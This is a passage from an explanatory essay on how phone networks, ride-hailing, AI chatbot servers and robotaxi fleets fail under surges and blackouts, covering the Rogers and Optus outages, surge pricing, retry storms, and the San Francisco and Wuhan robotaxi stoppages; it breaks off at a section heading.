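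Docomo's experience in 2011 may not apply to chatbots, although they also use data. Docomo could control voice and data separately at the time, so a flood of calls did not have to block messages. On 4G and 5G, calls usually travel as data over the same radio channels as other traffic, and operators can give them priority. In the Iberian blackout, Portuguese operators prioritized basic calls and text messages, Kehoe reports. That priority would not cover a typed question to a chatbot, which networks carry as ordinary internet data.

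### How a half-working network can block its own fallback

If a phone can't find its own company's network, it can use any other network in range, but only for emergency calls. This backup helped in Portugal, where the emergency number 112 still worked on mobile phones wherever at least one network was up, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). The backup can fail if the phone's own network is broken but still appears to be available.

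On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services nationwide for about a day. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to staff who deleted a filter from some routers during an upgrade. A flood of routing data then overwhelmed the core routers, which crashed within minutes. Mobile and home connections shared this core, so more than 12 million customers lost service.

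Rogers' cell sites kept transmitting during the outage, even though its core network had failed. Customers' phones could still find a Rogers signal, so they did not automatically switch to a rival to call 9-1-1, and a large proportion of customers could not reach the emergency services. Some newer phones did search for another network, and more phones would have done so if the cell sites had also stopped transmitting. A few calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly recovered.

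Rogers might have freed the phones to connect to other networks by switching off its own cell sites, but this would have been hard. Its engineers reached their equipment through the core network that had crashed, and they talked to one another on Rogers phones. The company had to send staff to remote sites and give them SIM cards from rival carriers. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

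Canada's government told phone companies to agree on emergency roaming (Scott, 2022, *Statement by Ian Scott, Chairperson and CEO of the CRTC*). Such an agreement doesn't help if phones stay connected to the broken network. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test roaming with its radio network working and its core network down.

Optus, an Australian phone company, had a different kind of partial failure on 18 September 2025. During a deadly outage of about 14 hours, 455 of 605 calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not connect, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes at length from Kerry Schott's review for the Optus board. Contractors were upgrading 18 firewalls and had finished 15. An engineer who had doubts about the procedure took the sixteenth out of service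 as a precaution, but nobody had first moved its traffic elsewhere. Ordinary calls kept working because the network rerouted them automatically, but it did not reroute emergency calls.

The phones should then have moved to another company's network. Schott found that the switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard only silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Many callers may have hung up, but this is unconfirmed.

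Optus's network also stopped trying to connect an emergency call after 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 seconds at other companies. Optus had cut this limit from 600 seconds to let one model of Google phone retry sooner after a failed call, and has since changed it back. Schott identified the limit as the only significant difference in how Optus and other Australian networks handled these calls, but asked for further investigation. It is therefore unclear how many calls failed because of the limit and how many because of the phones or impatient callers.

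Optus and its contractor needed 13 hours to understand the problem. Staff mistook early alerts for a side effect of the upgrade, and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in some regions. This was Optus's second such failure. *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024) reports that about 2,700 emergency calls went unanswered in November 2023 because a fault stopped other networks from picking them up. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over the 2025 outage.

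### What a chatbot needs from a damaged network

The figures on lost signal apply directly to chatbots, but the congestion figures apply less well because text uses so little data. The table uses rough data sizes and compares the lowest median speed in Portugal during the blackout with a slow 2G connection.

| What the phone sends or receives | Rough size | Time at 15 megabits per second | Time at 50 kilobits per second |
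|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer, including the app's extra data | 50 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 8 seconds |
| One minute of a voice call, one way | 100 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Photo | 3 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 8 minutes |
| One minute of video | 7.5 megabytes | 4 seconds | 20 minutes |

A typed question could get through on a connection too poor for video. An eight-second wait is tolerable for advice about medicine, provided the app doesn't time out first. A person who wants to show the chatbot a wound would do better to describe it than to send a photo.

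Even a short message cannot get through where the cell site is dead, as it was for most of Digi's customers. Where the site works, the phone must still register with the network and get a turn to transmit, and in a crowd this can be the bottleneck. When Rogers restored service, it limited how quickly phones could register, because millions trying at once might have overloaded the network again.

A chatbot also does not get the special treatment that emergency calls receive. A Digi customer within range of a working MEO mast could call 112 through it, but could not use it to reach a chatbot unless the companies had agreed to share their networks for data as well. Brazil's operators shared theirs from 6 May 2024, letting customers roam free of charge on one another's 3G, 4G and 5G networks, as Bertholdo and colleagues record. In a blackout, sharing networks this way puts extra load on the surviving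 sites while their owner is trying to make the batteries last. Allowing text but not video would keep that load down. Satellite links to phones could bypass the local masts.

Apps with a fallback could repeat the failure at Rogers. If a chatbot app switched to a small model on the phone only when the phone had no signal, it would not have switched for Rogers customers, whose phones had a signal all day. It would have kept sending questions to a network that was down. It would be better for the app to switch when no answer arrives within a set time. Optus's experience suggests that engineers should test that time limit on real phones in several kinds of failure, since the setting that helped one phone reconnect may have stopped others from getting through.

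AI companies could also overlook a regional failure, as Optus did. Portugal has fewer than 11 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, they would make up only about 1% of its users. Losing them would barely change the worldwide total. The error rate wouldn't reveal the failure either, because requests that never arrive aren't counted as errors. To notice, a company would have to compare each region's traffic with what it expects at that hour, which is how Cloudflare could see Portugal's traffic drop within minutes.

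## Surges in demand that shrink the capacity to serve

Japan's phone companies refused most calls after the 2011 earthquake to avoid congestion collapse, a state in which extra demand reduces the amount of work a system completes.

A surge in demand does more harm when it also reduces how many requests a service can answer. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 60. If 150 a minute arrive for 20 minutes, it falls 1,000 requests behind, but it still answers 100 a minute. When demand returns to 60, it clears the backlog at 40 a minute and catches up in 25 minutes. If crowding instead cuts its output to 50 a minute, the backlog keeps growing even after demand returns to 60, because ten more requests arrive each minute than the service can answer.

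### How a surge reduces the number of taxi trips

Economists have studied this problem closely in ride-hailing apps such as Uber. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, divide the L drivers at work into three groups: idle, driving to a passenger, and carrying one. Let Q be the number of trips per minute, t the average length of a trip and T the average time a driver takes to reach the passenger. At any moment tQ drivers are carrying someone and TQ are on their way to a pickup, so:

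L = I + tQ + TQ

Here I is the number of idle drivers. It depends on T, because short pickups require plenty of idle cars spread around the city. Solving for Q gives:

Q = (L − I(T)) / (t + T)

The rate of trips equals the number of busy drivers divided by the time each job takes. Longer pickups leave fewer drivers idle, but they also make each job take longer. At first the gain in busy drivers has the larger effect, so the rate of trips rises. Beyond a certain pickup time, the extra driving outweighs that gain and the rate falls.

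This invented example has 100 drivers, 15-minute trips and I = 400/T², where I is the number of idle drivers and T is the pickup time in minutes. T is squared because halving the distance to the nearest idle car takes about four times as many idle cars. The driver numbers below are rounded.

| Pickup time | Idle | Driving to a passenger | Carrying a passenger | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
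| 2.5 minutes | 64 | 5 | 31 | 2.1 |
| 6 minutes | 11 | 25 | 63 | 4.2 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 49 | 49 | 3.3 |
| 30 minutes | Fewer than 1 | 66 | 33 | 2.2 |

Drivers complete the most trips when pickups take just under six minutes. The same drivers complete about as many trips when pickups take 30 minutes as when they take 2.5, but at 30 minutes two-thirds of them are driving empty cars across the city, while at 2.5 minutes most are parked and waiting for a passenger.

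A surge can push the service from the second row of the table to the fourth. If people request five trips a minute, the app sends out idle drivers faster than others finish their trips. The next passenger's nearest idle car is then farther away, so its driver is busy for longer, and the shortage keeps getting worse until enough people refuse to wait. Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase. At a fixed fare, the average driver earns about half as much in the fourth row as in the second. If 20 of the 100 drivers went home, the rest would complete only 1.8 trips a minute at the fourth row's pickup time.

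Taxis hailed in the street don't have this problem, because the trip starts as soon as the driver stops. They are less efficient than ride-hailing on most days, but in Castillo and colleagues' model they can outperform an app caught in a wild goose chase.

### Evidence from Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues tested the model on Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They sorted half-hour periods into five groups by the number of drivers at work, to compare periods with similar supply. The number of trips rose as the expected pickup time increased to about five minutes, then fell as pickup times grew longer. This pattern was clearest in the three groups with the fewest drivers.

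The model also predicts that a wild goose chase starts when the number of idle drivers falls below a certain fraction of the number driving to a passenger, between a quarter and a half depending on conditions such as traffic. The ratio of idle drivers to those on their way to a pickup was below a half in 11.4% of the periods and below a quarter in 1.4%. As it dropped towards a half, the share of requests that ended without a trip began to rise steeply, mainly because riders cancelled.

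This is decent evidence for the mechanism, with some limits. Uber was already raising fares to prevent such failures, so the records contain few severe cases. Snow or heavy traffic could also lengthen pickups and reduce trips, even with plenty of idle drivers. Knoepfle worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

### Twenty-six minutes without surge pricing

Uber's surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when requests exceed the supply of drivers. Early on 1 January 2015, riders in New York were paying 2.7 times the normal fare when the pricing software failed at 1:24 am. Fares then returned to normal until 1:50 am. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, examined what happened in a few dozen blocks around Madison Square Garden.

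Published accounts of the result contradict each other. Hall and colleagues write in the abstract on Uber's website that the share of unfulfilled requests rose to 25%. But according to PYMNTS's *Uber Says Surge Pricing Is Critical To App's Efficiency*, Hall and Kendrick wrote in a blog post that only 25% of requests were completed.

The paper supports the blog post. Journalists who looked at its chart of the share of requests that drivers completed put the low point at under 25% (CBS News, *Uber defends surge pricing with NYC case study*) or under 20% (Cook, in *These elegant charts show why Uber's hated surge pricing...*). Hall and colleagues also write that "most were left without a ride at all", which can't be true if three-quarters of requests succeeded. The completed and unfulfilled shares appear to be swapped in the abstract.

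The completion rate could be low only because more people requested rides, so the number of completed trips matters too. CBS News reports that requests doubled during the failure. If nearly all requests succeeded before the failure and fewer than a quarter succeeded during it, the number of completed trips fell by at least half.

Longer pickups probably explain only a small part of that fall. The average wait doubled to eight minutes, which would make the pickup and a 15-minute trip together take about a fifth longer and cut the number of trips each driver could make by about a sixth. Most of the fall must then have come from a shortage of drivers in the area. Some may have gone home when the fare fell, and others may have been carrying passengers elsewhere. Nobody can tell how many did either, because the same fault stopped Uber from collecting data on drivers.

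Two of the three authors, Hall and Kendrick, worked for Uber, which had an interest in defending surge pricing. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Uber's data, but the company did not pay him. For comparison, they describe the end of a concert at Madison Square Garden one night in March 2015. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times normal, the number of drivers nearby doubled, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average. Every request succeeded, but about half of the people who opened the app closed it without requesting a ride, so the success rate excludes those who balked at the price.

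### Overload that outlasts its cause

Software can stay overloaded after a surge ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. It often takes the form of a retry storm. When an app gets no answer within a set time, it sends the request again. If the first copy is still waiting in the queue, the server has the same job twice. As *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains, the retries can keep a server congested even after real demand has fallen below its capacity.

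The server may be working at full speed on answers that nobody is waiting for anymore. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives an example in which useful work stays near zero long after the original disturbance ends.

Metastable failures are rare but account for some of the largest outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, which found that retries helped sustain more than half of them, more than any other cause. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

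ChatGPT had an outage with several of these features on 20 April 2026. A temporary fault overloaded the system that checks whether users may send requests. OpenAI reports that retries, caching and traffic routing then amplified the overload and kept the service from recovering smoothly. Engineers had to reduce the load and move traffic to healthy servers, and the disruption lasted about 100 minutes. OpenAI doesn't say when the fault ended, so it is unclear how long the overload outlasted it. By contrast, ChatGPT's overload on 14 July ended once engineers had removed its cause.

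### How retries can trap an AI model

AI services are vulnerable to retry storms because their answers take a long time to produce. An ordinary web server may send a page in a few thousandths of a second. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, often over many seconds, and the conversation occupies scarce memory on the processor until the answer is complete. Even a short surge can therefore create a backlog long enough that apps time out and retry.

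In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced such a failure with three small open models, each running on a single processor. They sent requests at 60% of the server's capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. The simulated app waited two minutes for each answer and retried up to three times.

The surge left a backlog of about three minutes' work, so requests reached the processor after the app had stopped waiting for them. With retries off, the main test model recovered within eight or nine minutes. With retries on, no request made in the 12 minutes after the surge received an answer on any of the three models. The app was sending each request four times, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%. The main test model's server was still completing jobs at over 95% of its capacity, so an operator who checked only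 how busy it was would have seen little wrong.

When demand surged to only 150% of capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries. The backlog was about 54 seconds, within the app's two-minute limit.

Zhang and Wang found that making the server drop a request when the app gave up on it helped a little but did not restore service in any run, because a typical retry reached the processor less than half a second before its own time limit. Connecting each retry to the answer already in progress worked much better, and every request got an answer, though some came late. Combining the two remedies failed at first because the server had already dropped the answer the retry was supposed to join. Having the server wait ten seconds before dropping it solved the problem.

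The experiment used artificial prompts and an app with a strict two-minute limit. By default, OpenAI's official Python library retries twice and waits up to ten minutes for each new piece of data. If an app gave up on an answer after ten minutes, the same loop could begin only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

### When the server forgets what it has read

AI agents, which call a model many times to complete a task, can also cause a collapse without retries. Each call sends the whole conversation again. To save work, the server keeps the text it has already processed in a memory called the prefix cache and processes only what is new. A surge of agents can fill the cache, so the server deletes some conversations from it and has to process them from the start at the next call. Tasks then take longer, so more of them are in progress at once, competing for the same cache.

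Re-reading old text closely resembles the "wild goose chase" in ride-hailing, in which drivers spend their time travelling to distant passengers. Both keep a scarce resource busy without completing anything new. In both cases, the feature that makes the service efficient on a normal day also makes it vulnerable to a surge.

In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrival rate of agent tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to normal. Over the next hour, the server's useful output fell from 138 tasks an hour to 17, and the typical wait for the first word of a reply rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. The total number of model calls it completed fell by only a fifth, which means that much of the damage was delay. Before the surge, the server had been using a twelfth of its capacity for reading text. In a related test, removing the tasks left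 over from a surge restored service within two minutes.

Two other teams found the same trap. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran pairs of servers with identical normal traffic and gave one of each pair a five-minute burst of extra tasks. In nine of 12 pairs, only the server that received the burst stayed degraded, at about half its usual output. In two pairs, both servers degraded, although the normal load was only about 70% of what a server with a working cache could sustain. Huang and Liu attribute this to rare large fluctuations in arrivals, not to overload. Servers without a cache did not get stuck, but they could handle so much less that the researchers had to test them at about a quarter of the arrival rate.

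In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) added 200 tasks within a minute in each of 30 runs. The server was still finding nothing useful in its cache when each run ended two hours later. Capping the number of tasks in progress prevented this in 30 matching runs, though in one group of tests new tasks waited an average of seven or eight minutes to start.

Recovering from a collapse can take stronger action than preventing one. When Huang and Liu limited new tasks on collapsed servers, only two of eight recovered, and those took more than 20 minutes. Pausing tasks that had already started restored every server within six minutes. They estimate that a collapsed server could clear its backlog unaided only if arrivals fell to just over a third of the rate it had handled before the burst, so waiting for demand to return to normal would not be enough.

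All three teams used small installations and recorded or artificial tasks, and none has shown that this trap caused a public outage. A person asking one short question depends little on the cache, but she could still have to wait behind agents that depend on it heavily if they share her server.

### Could a disaster set off a collapse?

A disaster in one country may not add much to a worldwide service's load. People in Portugal make up at most about 1% of ChatGPT's users. If they all asked ten times as many questions as usual, ChatGPT's total traffic would rise by only about 9%, and a blackout would stop many of those questions from arriving.

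AI companies split their servers into separate groups, and one group can run short while others have room. On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of one group of servers running GPT-5.2 for paying customers. OpenAI reports that errors lasted for 105 minutes. Engineers switched off some retries so that they would not add to the overload, moved capacity from elsewhere and started more servers. In a disaster, a group that served mainly one region could see a much larger proportional surge than the service as a whole.

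A rival's failure could also cause a big enough surge, since even a small part of ChatGPT's traffic would be a large addition to Claude's. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, ten minutes of 50% extra load could leave one type of installation stuck if it was already running near its limit, and 25% was enough for a smaller type. Those thresholds apply to agent tasks on particular equipment and can't be used to predict Claude's performance, but they show that a service can get stuck without receiving many times its usual traffic.

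### Price as a remedy

Castillo and colleagues prove that a high enough fare always ends a wild goose chase. In the invented example, if a higher fare deters enough riders to cut the pickup time from 30 minutes to six, drivers complete 4.2 trips a minute instead of 2.2, so almost twice as many people get a ride. The best argument for surge pricing is that, during a collapse, a higher fare increases how many people get rides as well as changing who gets them.

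It also makes setting the price too low much more damaging than setting it too high. In the model that Castillo and colleagues fitted to Manhattan, a fare 30% above the best level reduced the total benefit to riders, drivers and Uber by less than 4%, while a fare 30% below it reduced the benefit by 41%.

The objection to surge pricing is that it rations rides by ability to pay as well as by need. A rich person may pay triple to get home from a party while a poor person can't afford the fare to a hospital. Many people find this intolerable in an emergency. Uber faced outrage over its fares in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to *Uber's surge pricing is good for you, Uber study says* (Kokalitcheva, 2015). The article cites a 1986 study in which 80% of those polled considered price gouging unfair, and notes that more than 30 American states had laws against it. *Uber Slammed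 for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016) describes similar criticism after fares nearly doubled for people leaving the scene of an explosion.

During Sandy, Uber said that without higher fares it would have fewer than half as many drivers and several times the demand. It waived its own fees so that drivers received the whole fare. Uber now says it caps surge pricing in major emergencies that affect public safety. It capped fares at 2.8 times normal during a blizzard in January 2015, though Fortune (2015) doubted that this would persuade enough drivers to go out in the snow.

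Surge pricing may still help poorer riders over an ordinary year. In *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) finds that riders at every income level are better off, and drivers worse off, with surge pricing than with a single fare that Uber would set for all times. A single fare has to be high enough to prevent a collapse at the busiest hours, so riders overpay the rest of the time. However, this result doesn't show that price is a fair way to decide who gets a ride out of a flooded district.

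Ending a collapse requires reducing requests, and raising prices is only one way to do that. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that refusing some riders at random, or refusing those who are far from a car, would also work, but they object that such rules turn away people who value a ride highly and make the service less reliable. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), the journal version of their work, concludes that surge pricing performs better than changes to how the app matches riders with drivers. That conclusion assumes that willingness to pay measures a ride's value, which critics reject in an emergency.

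### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The ride-hailing formula does not apply to a chatbot, because servers don't have to travel to users. A question from the other side of the world takes a fraction of a second longer to arrive and doesn't occupy a processor on the way. An AI service also avoids the second spiral, in which low pay drives workers away, because its servers stay available when earnings fall.

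The case for surge pricing is weaker for chatbots than for ride-hailing. A higher fare can bring more drivers onto the road within minutes, but a higher price for chatbot answers can't add processors during a storm and could only discourage questions. Most people use chatbots free or for a flat monthly fee, so a provider would have to start charging by the question in the middle of the disaster. A subscription doesn't guarantee service either, since the OpenAI customers who lost access in February 2026 were mainly paying customers.

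AI companies also have more control than Uber over the waste that causes a collapse. They can match a repeated request to the answer already in progress, limit the number of agent tasks, and refuse less urgent requests before they reach a processor, while Uber's drivers always have to travel to their passengers. If a chatbot stayed down after a surge had passed, the cause would therefore more likely be a fault in its design than a shortage of computers.

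Robotaxis are the exception among AI services, because they drive to their customers. A surge in requests can send them on wild goose chases, as it does human drivers. Low fares don't take robotaxis off the road the way they send human drivers home, but L in the formula still falls if cars stop in the street to wait for overloaded remote assistance.

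## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped in the streets to wait for remote assistance that could not keep up.

Remote assistance is help that people at a distance give automated vehicles in deciding how to proceed. A Waymo car normally drives itself and requests help only in difficult situations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the person who responds gives advice but does not take control of the car. Other robotaxi companies also use remote staff, to varying degrees, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

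The car waits until an answer arrives. This is a sensible default for one car at a quiet junction, because pulling out at the wrong moment can kill someone, while waiting delays the drivers behind, who can usually go round. But if hundreds of cars stop at once, they can also block the way round, leaving buses and ambulances stuck behind them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo (2026) described the day in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The city gave its own account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The table combines the two accounts.

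| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:18 pm | Firefighters set out for the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic there and have to move it | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote assistance climb far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
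| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units | City |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak | City |

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. The company's lawyer told the regulator that Waymo had set the cars to request confirmation readily early in the service, out of caution, according to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). This approach had worked in smaller outages.

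Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, a period of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

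Some reports gave the number of stops as the number of stopped vehicles. Local News Matters wrote that the blackout left more than 1,500 cars inoperable, and SFCTA also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so the cars stopped about twice each on average, and nearly all of them drove on.

According to Waymo, some of the stops were caused not by dark signals but by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine waits, such as at a crowded merge. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of those crossings without a two-minute wait. But that share is an average for the whole day, and Waymo says the trouble was concentrated in the evening.

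### The city's account

The city counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car, and emergency services were mentioned in a fifth. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes.

The 42 incidents are probably an undercount, because they include only cases that somebody reported with a location, and city staff were busy with other work. The 1,593 stops overstate the problem because they include ordinary traffic delays. The number of serious obstructions by Waymo cars presumably lies between the two. Waymo could narrow the range by publishing the duration and location of each stop. Its lawyer at first told the regulator that even the number of stops was confidential. SFCTA reports that Waymo released the total three weeks later, but at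 a city hearing in March 2026 still declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The cars stopped on a day when the emergency services were already stretched. The city's emergency line took 3,978 calls, about 40% more than average, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the streets.

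The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes without an effective response, and the mayor had to text Waymo. The size of the December blackout therefore can't fully explain the long holds.

The two accounts conflict on some points. Waymo describes no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, yet firefighters had to move one of its cars at about 2:20 pm, and dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars. The city has records of at least four, though its count covers driverless cars from any company.

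Waymo also wrote that suspending the service had kept its cars from adding to the congestion, but the city's reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension. Cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to park or drive back to a depot through the same dark junctions, and some depots had lost power too.

Waymo's share of responsibility for the gridlock is harder to determine. The company mainly blames the dark traffic signals, and the city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from the blackout's. The blocked ambulance and fire units are stronger evidence of harm because dispatchers recorded them at the time.

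### How a small team can stop a large fleet

A remote-assistance team can be much smaller than the fleet because on a normal day few cars need help at the same time. During a blackout, every car in the area may request help at once.

In an invented example, 800 cars share ten remote agents. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 1,200 answers an hour. Normally each car sends a question every two hours, or 400 an hour across the fleet. In the blackout each moving car sends 2.5 questions an hour, so the fleet would send 2,000 if every car were moving.

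The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no further questions. It grows until the cars still moving send only as many questions as the team can answer:

Cars moving = C / q

C is the number of questions the team can answer per hour, and q is the number a moving car sends per hour. If C is 1,200 and q is 2.5, then 480 cars are moving and 320 are waiting at any time. The average wait is 16 minutes.

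| Situation | Cars | Agents | Questions per moving car per hour | Cars waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 800 | 10 | 0.5 | About 3 |
| Blackout | 800 | 10 | 2.5 | 320 |
| Blackout, twice the agents | 800 | 20 | 2.5 | Fewer than 20 |
| Blackout, twice the cars | 1,600 | 10 | 2.5 | 1,120 |
| Blackout, fewer questions | 800 | 10 | 1 | About 7 |
| Blackout, fewer questions, twice the cars | 1,600 | 10 | 1 | 400 |

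The formula does not include the size of the fleet. Once the team is fully busy, each additional car means one more car waiting on the streets. If the company doubled both the cars and the agents, 40% of the cars would still be waiting, but drivers would have to get around 640 of them instead of 320. This supports the city's argument that the risk increases with the number of vehicles.

The queue also builds quickly. In this example, about 200 cars are waiting after 24 minutes and about 290 after 55 minutes, when the invented fleet is close to its worst state. Waymo took roughly 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. The example is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores traffic. A stopped car can hold up the robotaxis behind it, and if they also send questions, the fleet could approach congestion collapse.

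Nobody outside Waymo can put the real numbers into the formula. At the March hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity. It did say that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency workers. The hotline was the city's backup when remote assistance failed to move a car, so remote assistance and its backup slowed down at the same time.

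### Marking a region as blacked out

Waymo's main remedy reduces q. The company can now notify cars in a region of a blackout, so they send fewer questions about dark signals. Staff also get an alert when these questions spike. In the invented example, cutting the questions from 2.5 an hour to one nearly eliminates the queue without adding agents. The last row of the table shows that this gain disappears if the fleet keeps growing but the team doesn't. In August 2026 the regulator approved a wider service area for Waymo in northern and southern California (CPUC (2026)).

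The remedy seems well suited to another blackout like the one in December. It would help much less after a major earthquake, for which San Francisco has been planning for years. Cars might then send questions about fallen masonry, fire hoses, crowds in the road or a collapsed bridge, as well as dark signals. In its filing, the city mentions damage to the roads that emergency vehicles and evacuees would need, and gas leaks that start fires.

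An earthquake could also break the connection between the cars and the agents. The mobile network evidently worked well enough in December for the cars to send thousands of messages, since the problem was too many questions. In a long outage like the Iberian blackout, many cars could lose their signal and be unable to receive answers or a notice that their region has a blackout. Waymo would have to send people through damaged streets to fetch the cars. It needed at least 63 such retrievals in December, when the roads were intact.

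A shared notice can also lead many cars to make the same bad decision within minutes. Marking a region is meant to make every car there cross junctions more decisively, which could be a mistake if the notice were wrong or if the junctions had another danger that called for caution. This risk is probably worth taking for dark signals, because a four-way stop is a familiar rule that human drivers follow without asking anyone. It would be much harder to justify for a road that an earthquake had damaged.

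### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on a Tuesday evening, though no disaster was under way. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars halted on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026).

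A traffic police officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped, Reuters (2026) reported. A later Chinese article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries.

Passengers could open the doors, but getting out on an expressway was risky. Lu Guanggu stayed in his car on a raised section of the Third Ring Road because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Customer service did not answer his calls, and it was about half an hour before the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). A third reached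 an agent through the emergency button in under half a minute, and the agent told him to get out and offered a refund (金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)).

### What stopped the cars

In a preliminary finding, police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and continued to investigate the cause. Baidu had not publicly explained the stoppage by early September, 金融科技日报 reports. The best-supported guess is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. 凤凰网科技's July article states as fact that the lost connection triggered a "minimum-risk" routine, which stopped the cars where they were, but names no source.

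The passengers' experiences suggest the mobile network was working. At least one emergency call connected quickly, and Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after its emergency system responded. That would fit a fault in Baidu's own systems better than a loss of phone signal. However, three passengers are a small sample, and faulty software sent to many cars could also stop them together.

An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press said that Waymo's cars had stopped under the same kind of minimum-risk routine in San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing, however, the cars were in contact with the remote team and waiting for a reply, and most of them drove on when they got one.

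It is also unclear whether the Wuhan failure stopped most of the local fleet or a small part of it. Baidu has not published the size of its fleet, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). Caixin Global's AI-generated summary gives more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan alone as of late 2024, so 100 cars would be at most a tenth of the local fleet. But they could be most of it if the fleet is as small as a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), suggests. That report gives "hundreds" of cars across more than a dozen cities.

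The share of cars that stopped would help identify the cause. If nine in ten kept driving, either the broken component served only some of the fleet or the cars failed only in certain situations, and Baidu might limit the next failure by dividing its systems further. If nearly all stopped, the whole local fleet probably depended on one component.

### The official response

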